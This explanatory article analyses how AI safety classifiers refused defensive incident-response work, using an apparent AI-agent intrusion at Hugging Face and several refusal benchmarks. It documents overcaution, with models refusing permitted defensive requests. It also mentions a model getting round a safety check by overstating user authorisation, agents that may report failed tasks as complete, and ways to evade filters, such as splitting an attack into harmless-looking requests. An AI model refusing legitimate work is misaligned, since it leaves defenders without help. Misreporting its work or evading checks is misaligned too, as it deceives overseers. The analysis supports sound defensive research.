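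Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It believed the technique had only allowed routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic was assessing a failure of its own product, but others could repeat its test. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

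Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The new classifier stopped the technique almost every time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed only harmless work, then the fix made the model less useful to defenders and did little to stop attackers. The change may still have been worth making to get the model back on sale. The first recovered action in the Hugging Face intrusion came eight days later, so Hugging Face's responders encountered the filters soon after Anthropic tightened them. No published evidence shows whether this change caused any of the refusals they received.

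### How often the filters fire

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions covers everyone who used Fable 5, including people who wanted help with an email.

A much higher figure comes from FrontierBench, a benchmark that includes hard software engineering tasks. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that the classifiers flagged 42% of calls to Fable 5 and 5% of calls to Opus 5. The drop is about 88%, close to the 85% that Anthropic predicted in its announcement. According to a footnote in the announcement, Opus 4.8 took over when the classifiers refused, so the published scores for both models partly reflect the performance of that older model.

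*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results for another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%. If that is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

These rates count different things, so they don't conflict. A session can contain hundreds of calls, and one flag is enough to include the whole session in the 5%. The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. None of the three figures isolates defensive security work, which other researchers have measured directly.

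Even a filter that is right about most requests will block far more harmless requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. **Illustration 1** uses invented round numbers. A hosted model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones, which comes to 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

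| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 |
| Allowed | 10 | 949,050 |

The filter blocks about 50 harmless requests for every malicious one. If the developer could cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% without missing more attacks, the filter would block 999 harmless requests, and about half of all its blocks would be correct.

The filter may still be worth using despite the 50-to-1 ratio. If one of those 990 requests would have led to a hospital losing its records, a developer could reasonably accept annoying many customers to stop it. But the ratio makes a flag alone weak evidence against the sender. It also counts every false positive equally, even though blocking a question about protein does much less harm than blocking a question about which credentials an intruder has just copied.

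**Illustration 2** concerns one long job. Hugging Face grouped the recovered attacker actions into about 6,280 clusters. Suppose a team makes one call to a hosted model for each cluster, and every call has the same independent chance of a false flag.

| False-flag rate per call | Expected calls stopped out of 6,280 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 6 |
| 5% | about 314 |

A filter with a 0.1% error rate would rarely interrupt a person who asks ten questions a day, but the chance of it letting all 6,280 calls through without a flag would be only about 0.2%. For an even chance of an uninterrupted run, it could make no more than about one mistake in 9,000 calls. Hugging Face has not published how many calls it made or how many failed, so these numbers illustrate how small error rates add up and are not an estimate of what happened to it.

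### Why the flags fall on the most important evidence

Illustration 2 is also too optimistic because it ignores which clusters the filter blocks. If a filter blocked six clusters at random, a responder could probably manage without them, because most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed and the blocked clusters would most likely contain failed commands or routine reconnaissance.

Real filters react to content that resembles an attack rather than blocking at random, and in an attack log this content matters most. A filter is likely to pass a directory listing, which explains little. It is more likely to block the payload that gave the intruder control, the commands that used a stolen key and the messages to the command-and-control channel, which the responder needs to find out what the intruder took. If those entries are blocked, a team could get answers for 99.9% of its clusters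 and still not know how the attacker got in.

Benchmark results show that filters can flag questions in some subjects more often than in others. According to the article on Fable 5's benchmark problems, the model's overall score fell to 74.92% when evaluators counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The filters must have stopped more than a third of those questions. These were science questions, not security ones, but an average over all subjects would hide frequent refusals in security in the same way.

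One flagged entry may also cause later questions about harmless entries to be blocked, because Anthropic's classifier assesses the whole conversation, including any payload the agent has read and kept in its working text. This risk is inferred from the classifier's design, and Hugging Face has not reported seeing it. A team might reduce it by starting a new conversation for each cluster, but the agent would then lose the context it needs to connect the clusters.

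Because dangerous content triggers the flags, defenders can sometimes learn from them. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike on 28 October 2026, describes a method called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. It finds that safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can point defenders to problems they can interpret and act on.

In a code review, for example, if a model reads 200 files without trouble and the filter blocks the conversation at the next one, that file deserves a closer look by a person. A block could be an especially useful signal with Fable 5, because Anthropic designed its classifiers to block the discovery of flaws that other models can't easily find. But a wide safety margin causes many false alarms, and a block gives no details about the flaw, so it is at best a reason to investigate. Attackers reviewing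 the same public code would presumably see the same refusals and could draw the same conclusion.

### Why fallback did not rescue Hugging Face

Anthropic writes in its developer guide that another Claude model can "usually" serve a request that Fable 5 refuses. Hugging Face still had to switch to GLM-5.2, and neither company has explained why falling back to another Claude model didn't help. Anthropic's documentation suggests some possible reasons, but these are all inferences.

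The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face never turned fallback on. It used commercial APIs, where customers have to opt in. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a beta feature, with a version label dated 1 June, that let customers name Opus 4.8 as the fallback in each request. Anthropic did not release automatic fallbacks for the API until 24 July, eleven days after the last recovered action. A team responding to a break-in could easily have missed an optional beta setting.

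But the fallback setting probably wouldn't have solved the problem. According to Hugging Face's timeline and another DeepLearning.AI article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team tried both Claude Opus and Fable, and both failed. Hugging Face didn't give the version of Opus, but it was most likely Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 wasn't out yet. Opus 4.8 was also the only model that the trial feature could fall back to. If that was the version the team tried, fallback would have sent the payloads to a second model that also refused them. When every model in a fallback chain declines, the final refusal stands, according to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, its software for testing models. Refusal by both models is the most convincing explanation, because it holds whether or not Hugging Face had configured fallback.

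Smaller technical limits could have added to the trouble. In Inspect, only a classifier's block triggers the switch to the fallback model, not a refusal written by the model itself. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its rate limit, Anthropic's system returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly. A job with thousands of calls in a few hours is the kind that runs into rate limits.

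Opus 4.8 would very likely have been good enough to read the logs if it had not refused, since GLM-5.2, which ranked about level with it, did the work.

### The filters in late 2026

Anthropic has since loosened some of its filters. Opus 5, released the day after the first full week of public discussion about the Hugging Face refusals, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic, used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions, and found that Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's.

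Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same permission for source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and the model's filters still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

A request that Fable 5.1 refuses can now fall back to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a page about the cost of retries. API customers must still set up this fallback themselves, including for Fable 5.2, the current version.

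In July, Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering as benign work that its classifiers should leave alone. In October, it said on its verification programme page that anyone can use the generally available models to triage security alerts, but that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. A responder without an exemption could now expect help deciding whether the forty lines of log show an attack, but might still get a refusal when asking what the payload did.

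## How often models refuse defensive work

The published flag rates for Fable 5's filters cover all kinds of customers and tasks. To learn how often models refuse defenders in particular, researchers have to collect requests they know are defensive and count the refusals.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse defensive work. The study was done at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. It used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. Each exchange consisted of one request and one answer. The competition's rules permitted the students' work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

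The answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help". Their single refusal rate included flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that avoided usable detail.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
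| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

It is strange that system hardening has the highest refusal rate, because changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into is about the most purely defensive task on the list. The paper gives no counts for the task categories, but 7 refusals out of 16 requests would produce the 43.8% figure, so this result may rest on very few cases.

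### Attack vocabulary

The researchers made a list of 11 words that attackers often use, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "C2". Models refused requests containing at least one of these words 2.72 times as often as requests containing none.

Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' own requests by whether a listed word appeared, rather than writing matched pairs that differed only in vocabulary. They describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but a student who types "payload" may well be asking for something riskier than a student who doesn't, so the ratio mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the task.

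The listed words also explain few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word, and that models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals (88%) were of requests with none of the words.

This is why keywords predicted refusals so poorly. The researchers scored each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation together scored 0.572.

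A predictor based on embeddings did much better, at 0.827. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Refused requests also clustered together. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered request.

The paper suggests in its results section that models match keywords, but later concludes that they respond to how close a request's meaning is to harmful material. The second explanation fits the numbers better but goes a little beyond them, because an embedding also captures topic, length and style, and the researchers didn't measure each request's distance from known harmful ones. They acknowledge that what the boundary represents is an open question.

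Replacing "payload" with a blander word probably won't help a responder much if the request is still recognisably about an attack.

### Stating authorisation

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students indicated that they were defenders, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the usual name for the defending side), and 11.6% of requests without such a signal. When a request contained both the signal and attack vocabulary, models refused 50.0% of the time, the highest rate in the study.

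Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or the models may have learned that people who try to trick them often claim to be authorised. The second explanation would give some reason for caution, since anyone can make that claim, as the intruder in OALABS Research's logs did.

A simpler possibility is that people mention their authorisation when their request sounds bad. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the task, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused requests without the authorisation signals and sent them again. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, close to the rate for requests that had never mentioned authorisation.

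This is the paper's best evidence that the wording itself matters, but it is fairly weak. The fall amounts to roughly ten answers, and the paper describes no control in which the researchers repeated the refused requests unchanged. Models often answer the same request differently on a second attempt, so some of the ten might have succeeded anyway.

The example in the paper raises another doubt. To train people for a competition, a student asked Llama for a password sprayer, a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The model refused, then helped when the rewritten request mentioned a "challenge" instead of a "competition". This was inconsistent, but a password sprayer is an attack tool, and refusing to write one is easier to justify than refusing to explain a log entry.

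The 50.0% figure deserves the least weight. Working back from the published percentages, it represents about 5 refusals out of 10 requests.

The definition of authorisation was also loose. The researchers counted "our network", "pentest" and "defender" as signals, along with "blue team" and "authorized", so a question about Microsoft's Defender antivirus program could apparently count as a claim to be authorised.

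The study gives good reason to doubt that stating a role reliably gets a model to help, but much weaker reason to think it backfires. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proposing that safeguards judge a request's technical content instead of its stated purpose.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a company blog post, reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but that this effect disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation. The post gives no figures for this.

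### Errors in the count

Campbell and colleagues checked their phrase search against human judgment on 200 answers. The search flagged 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted only 35%. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

The overall rate may be more accurate than that suggests. The agreement figures imply that 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals, and that the search missed 5 refusals among the 100 answers it didn't flag. The sample clearly contained a larger share of refusals than the full set, where the search flagged only 12.2% of answers. If the same error rates held across the full set, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers would be real refusals and the search would have missed about 105 others, for a total of 294, or 12.3%. Five missed refusals are too few for a reliable estimate, but the false flags and missed refusals could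 roughly cancel out.

The search's errors are less likely to cancel out in the comparisons between tasks. It counted an answer as a refusal if it contained even one of the listed phrases, which included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A model that correctly told a student that a script was potentially malicious would therefore have been counted as refusing, as would one that explained what an exposed service could be used for by an intruder. Such answers are common in malware analysis and rare in, say, firewall configuration, so the search probably exaggerated the difference in refusal rates between the two.

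In the blog post, Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that counting vague answers would raise the figure. According to the paper, the 12.2% already includes vague answers.

The paper also doesn't report how the refusals affected the teams. Its methods section describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the results section doesn't include the comparison. The effect of a refusal on a student could have ranged from ten seconds spent rephrasing the request to the loss of a server.

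### Log analysis

The researchers recorded no refusals for log analysis, yet Hugging Face had trouble getting models to analyze its logs. Most of this apparent contradiction comes from how the researchers sorted the requests.

Each request went into the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis was the last of the eight categories checked. A request to search a log therefore counted as malware analysis if it mentioned malware, vulnerability assessment if it mentioned an exploit, and incident response if it mentioned a breach. Passwords, firewalls and port scans also had their own categories. Only log requests that mentioned none of these things counted as log analysis. Such a request might be for help finding failed print jobs in a log, which a model has little reason to refuse.

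Under these rules, Hugging Face's requests to decode exploit payloads from a break-in would almost certainly have fallen into one of the categories with high refusal rates.

The requests and the models also differed. A student's single question about a log needn't include the attacker's code, whereas Hugging Face's agents submitted real payloads and command-and-control traffic in bulk. Fable 5 also had a separate classifier with a wide safety margin, which Anthropic built long after releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The zero refusal rate is therefore no evidence that current hosted models will read an attack log.

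*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail incident responders.

### Benchmarks that count both errors

Campbell and colleagues sent no malicious requests, so their study can't show whether Llama refused fewer students because it was better at telling them apart from malicious users or because it refused less often in general.

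CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024, measured how often models help with cyberattacks. It also introduced a false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model refuses. Meta found that many models could answer borderline but harmless requests. The requests were invented, and the models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now several generations old.

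Anthropic's figures suggest that cybersecurity is still one of the subjects on which newer models refuse harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Opus 4.5, released in 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

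SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports the most reassuring numbers. SpaceXAI ran a private benchmark called HackerBench on five models from 2026 with their normal safeguards on. Four refused none of the harmless tasks, and the fifth refused 1.1%. The models complied with between 6.9% and 35.7% of the requests that SpaceXAI thought they should refuse, and Grok 4.6 complied least often.

One of the five was Claude Opus 4.8, probably the version of Opus that refused to help Hugging Face. The benchmark results don't conflict with that refusal, because SpaceXAI counted dual-use requests among those a model should refuse. A responder's question about what an exploit does is dual-use, so refusing it could count as a success under that rule. The benchmark's harmless tasks were presumably much easier to recognise as harmless.

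The harmless set may also be small. If the 1.1% was a single refusal, the set contained about 90 tasks. A model can refuse none of 90 tasks and still have a true refusal rate of up to about 3%, which would interrupt a long log analysis many times.

Fable 5 was not among the five, and its results elsewhere were far worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found in June that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another tester, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on only about 8% of tasks in its broader index, mostly science questions.

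An academic benchmark found that models both refused harmless tasks and accepted tasks they should have refused. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked eight models to look for weaknesses in websites. In one test, the target was a bare practice server set up to appear under a real web address. The researchers considered this harmless and counted refusals as mistakes. In another, the agents worked on real websites of government, healthcare, power and transport organisations, into which the researchers had inserted vulnerable pages. The researchers thought the models should always refuse this work.

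| Model | Refused the practice server | Refused the real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |

Most of these models refused the harmless job and accepted the harmful one. The researchers also changed their instructions between the tests, so the target wasn't the only difference. Still, the models inspected the target, recognised a live system and then refused, as Jones and colleagues wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs on the real websites.

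They also calculated a utility score by multiplying a model's success rate on practice servers by the share of jobs it didn't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 74%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 13%. But the researchers attribute Gemini's score to a general reluctance to refuse, which also makes the model riskier in ways the utility score doesn't measure.

This benchmark covers authorised attack testing, not break-in investigations, and all the models it tested are older than Fable 5. It is good evidence that a model can refuse many requests without refusing the right ones, but it does not measure how often models refuse incident responders.

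### A test for incident response

These results don't give a good estimate of how often a model today would refuse a responder who has a real attack log. A better test would need long logs, real payloads, many calls and matched malicious requests.

The logs should come from real or closely simulated intrusions and keep their original proportions, with a few successful attack steps among thousands of failures and routine events. The tester should give them to an agent that carries its findings from one step to the next, because testing with single questions can't show whether a payload in the first hundred lines causes a filter to block harmless questions later.

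Testers should use real payloads and give the models each one in both scrambled and plain form. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that testers need the plain version to tell whether the content or the scrambling caused a refusal. A 99% refusal rate on scrambled harmless requests is alarming if the model refuses 10% of the same requests in plain text, but unremarkable if it refuses 95% of them.

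Tests need many calls because even small refusal rates matter on long jobs. To show with reasonable confidence that a filter stops fewer than 0.1% of harmless calls, a tester needs about 3,000 independent calls in a row without a refusal. The tests should also run through the same commercial service customers use, with its classifiers on.

Each malicious request would be matched to a responder's request, with the same payload but a different purpose. For example, a responder might ask which credentials a script copied, while an attacker might ask for help getting the script past a particular defence. Suppose, hypothetically, that one safeguard blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 90% of the responders', while another blocks 80% of the attackers' and 5% of the responders'. The first safeguard would rank higher in a test with only malicious requests, although it hardly distinguishes the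 two groups. The second lets through four times as many malicious requests, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage they could lead to.

Testers should report results separately for different kinds of request. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) criticises benchmarks for mixing requests for working malicious software with requests for explanations of attack techniques, because nobody can interpret the combined refusal rate. The student requests at Scale AI had the same problem, since they ranged from questions about how something works to a request for the password sprayer.

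Testers could properly measure how statements of authorisation affect refusals with little extra work. They would add a statement to a randomly chosen half of otherwise identical requests and repeat each request several times. This would separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the task, and both from chance.

The most important measure is whether the agent finishes the investigation correctly. *SIR-Bench* (2026) is a useful template for measuring this. It tests an incident-response agent on 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms, and scores how well the agent tells them apart. The agent in the paper caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. A test of refusals could use similar scoring and check whether the agent found how the attacker got in, listed every stolen credential and put the events in the right order.

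The number of blocked calls doesn't show how much defensive work is lost, because losing a few pieces of evidence can ruin an investigation. In *StateFence* (2026), a paper on protecting defensive agents from misleading text planted by attackers, agents running on four different models completed an average of 46.1% of their investigations with a broad filter that hadn't been designed for the task. They completed 95.3% with a filter that kept the indicators of compromise. Neither filter was a refusal safeguard, but the comparison shows how much work can be lost when a filter removes evidence that an agent needs.

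Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that frontier models complied with most realistic requests for security help but were only moderately accurate. The test should therefore compare each hosted model with the substitute a team would actually use. It should also record whether the agent reports a blocked entry or omits it from its findings without comment.

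A security team could run a small version of this test on logs from its own past incidents, after removing any live credentials. Cisco Talos advises teams to audit how often their models refuse, though it publishes no refusal rates itself. The team would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed its model or filters, which Anthropic did several times between June and December 2026.

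## Telling a responder from an attacker by the content of the request

Hugging Face's responders wanted to know what had already happened on their servers. An attacker could have pasted in the same log but would have had little use for most of the answers. A filter that considered what the user was asking for, as well as the attack code in the request, might therefore have let the responders' requests through without helping attackers much.

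Before the break-in, Anthropic had a written list of permitted and blocked security work that treated log analysis as benign. The list was public by 3 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). The rules for Claude Opus, the other model Hugging Face tried, seem to have been similar. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which predates the company's October changes, lists two kinds of blocked activity: work that is almost always malicious, and high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Reading a log fits neither category. The written rules would therefore have allowed most of what Hugging Face wanted, and the classifiers presumably misapplied them.

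### Irregular's five properties

The most detailed public proposal for judging requests by content comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Linder and colleagues published it in February 2026. Security experts wrote a set of benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rated their technical substance, ignoring any purpose the user stated. When two requests had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the experts revised the rating scheme. The final version rates requests on five properties.

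| Property | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do by answering | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were malicious | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10); expert (10 or more) |
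| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such a request | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

The less work an answer leaves for the attacker, the more it contributes to an attack. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the user also asks for an exploit, the contribution is meaningful. If the user then asks the model to find targets online and run the exploit against them, the contribution reaches the top level.

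Risk covers how far the harm could spread, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether anyone would notice in time. Harm that stays in one place and is easy to undo is negligible. Linder and colleagues gave a request to tamper with a hospital's backup power the highest risk rating because patients could die.

The paper combines three of the properties to estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of success, and risk indicates how much damage that success would do. Defensive value comes from benefit and frequency, and also from complexity, because an expert answer gives a small security team skills it lacks. The paper assesses harm one answer at a time, since a few attacks cause most of the damage, but adds up the benefit across all legitimate users.

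Under the framework, the developer chooses which combinations to allow. The paper gives three example policies as decision trees. The strictest considers only risk and defensive benefit, while the other two use all five properties. If a request has a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant benefit, the middle policy allows it when such requests are quite common and refuses it when they are quite uncommon. The most permissive policy allows it either way.

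Rating requests by risk, complexity and expected frequency is more precise than sorting them by attack technique. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Established catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class. Irregular's experts gave the Windows question lower risk and complexity and a higher expected frequency, because administrators often do this on Windows and antivirus software would probably catch abuse.

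But the paper doesn't include a working filter or measure how many mistakes one would make. The experts rated requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and suggest using traffic data instead.

Their examples also suggest that an attacker could disguise the content of a request. One request asks the model to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about a range of addresses. The experts rated it medium risk, and only the most permissive policy allows it. Another request asks for a new intrusion detection system and adds, several sentences later, that a range of addresses should be exempt from alerts. The experts rated this one low risk and judged that it would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The surrounding defensive work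 may have made the exemption look routine, even though it would be just as useful to an intruder.

### Three requests from a responder

**Illustration 3** applies the five properties to three requests a responder might make. Irregular's experts did not rate these requests, and another expert could reasonably set some of the ratings one level higher or lower.

| | List the indicators of compromise in a log | Decode a captured payload | Write a working exploit to confirm a flaw |
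|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Quite common | Quite uncommon |
| Strictest policy | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Middle policy | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
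| Most permissive policy | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The paper gives decisions for the exact combinations of ratings in the log and exploit columns, but the payload decision is inferred from similar combinations.

Requests from responders and attackers differ mainly in how much the answer would help an attack. Attackers already know which addresses they used and what their own payload does, so explaining these things saves them no work. Writing an exploit on request, however, may give them a tool that didn't exist before. Analyzing evidence of a past attack therefore usually adds little to a new one, even when the evidence is full of alarming code.

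The payload gets a higher risk rating than the log because its author isn't the only person who might ask about it. Another criminal who found it could learn a technique and reuse it. The author might also want to test whether a model can decipher the scrambled code. A description of which files the payload opened and where it sent them helps a responder a great deal and a copycat less, while a clean, runnable version of the code would help both.

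Two of Hugging Face's tasks are also harder to classify than the indicators. The responders had to list the credentials the agents had touched, and a thief who had stolen the same log would want the same list. A model would help the thief only a little, since a simple text search finds many keys, but the harm from a live key could be large. The responders also had to work out which of the attacker's actions had succeeded. Explaining why an attack step failed is close to debugging it, and Anthropic prohibits debugging malware. A filter could allow an explanation of the failure and block a corrected version, but a good explanation sometimes makes the correction obvious.

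Judging requests by their expected frequency could also work against responders. Linder and colleagues treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, while acknowledging that many legitimate tasks are rare. Most companies seldom investigate a serious break-in, and when they do, they suddenly submit thousands of pieces of attack code. A developer should compare this traffic with that of other incident responders, not with the customer's usual traffic.

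A better filter could probably have separated most of Hugging Face's work from an attacker's. The case is strongest for the timeline and the indicators, fairly strong for the payloads, and weaker for the credentials.

### The dispute over intent

Irregular ignores stated purpose because users can lie about it. Linder and colleagues give an example of models relying on it. Two requests asked a model to use a set of cloud credentials to find files whose names suggest passwords, download them, and delete the past day's audit logs. Three frontier models, which the paper doesn't name, refused one request and complied with the other. Only the preamble differed, and the one in the refused request apparently announced a malicious purpose.

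The models' worse mistake was to comply with requests to steal passwords and delete the evidence. Irregular's experts thought that these actions would carry out core steps of a theft and have limited defensive benefit, regardless of the preamble. In another example, three frontier models refused to help collect data from websites that try to block bots, which seems much less dangerous.

Still, refusing the openly malicious version was sensible. Few people falsely claim to be thieves, so an admission of malice is good evidence. Attackers can easily claim to be innocent, so a filter could take account of admissions but give reassurances little weight. This would catch some attackers, though only those careless enough to admit their intent.

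Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI want models to reason about intent and authorisation. They give the example of a persistence mechanism, which keeps an intruder's access alive after a restart. A defender's question about how one works is very close to a request for one to put in malware, so they conclude that a model can't tell the two apart from their meaning alone.

These results show that current models refuse requests that resemble other refused requests, but they don't establish that a request's content is insufficient to tell a responder from an attacker. Explaining a mechanism found on a hacked machine is different from supplying a new one that is ready to use, even if the two requests share a topic. Irregular's contribution rating captures that difference.

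The Scale AI researchers argue more convincingly that a model could in principle rely on a record instead of guessing, because authorisation in real security operations is explicit, auditable and based on a person's role. This matters most for autonomous agents. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an agent may fail and still report the task complete, leaving the system exposed. Operators also tend to tell their agents that they are authorised to analyse threats, and in the researchers' data such statements were associated with more refusals.

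The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Campbell and colleagues concede that users don't state their intent plainly, and propose training models on their mistaken refusals and giving them more of the conversation to judge from. Linder and colleagues also want to extend their framework to longer conversations, and suggest looser rules for users whose identity the developer has checked. Neither group would have a model trust users just because they say they are authorised.

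Developers also have good reason not to let models rely on unverified claims of authorisation. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and counts this as a weakness. Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model got around a safety check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, so even an agent's account of its own user's permission can be unreliable.

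Intent matters more for some requests than for others. A list of indicators is safe to give to almost anyone, so there is little to gain from checking who wants it. But a researcher and an attacker can ask for an exploit in exactly the same words. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw. On an ordinary account, the system flags the request or the model declines to write the exploit. On an account that OpenAI has vetted for defensive work, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Because the request is the same, its text alone can't justify both responses. Anthropic takes the same view of high-risk dual-use work and says the deciding question is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

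### Attacks split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can exploit a filter that judges one request at a time by dividing the work into several requests. Someone could easily split Irregular's cloud example into requests for a script that searches file names, then one that copies files to another server, and later instructions for clearing old logs. Administrators ask for all of these things, and each answer alone would contribute little to an attack.

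Linder and colleagues accept this objection and call their framework necessary but not sufficient. They cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example of safeguards failing because they were applied to single prompts. They don't reconstruct the campaign's requests, so the case shows that the problem is real but not how a filter would have rated each request.

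Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment* (2026) applies the same argument to the Hugging Face intrusion. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, writes that none of the more than 17,000 recorded actions was a violation by itself, because installing a package or using an available credential is normal behaviour. In its view, only the sequence was a violation. This is overstated, since hiding a program in a dataset so that someone else's server will run it is already an attack. But many of the other steps would have looked ordinary individually, and a monitor that checked them separately could have missed the connection between them.

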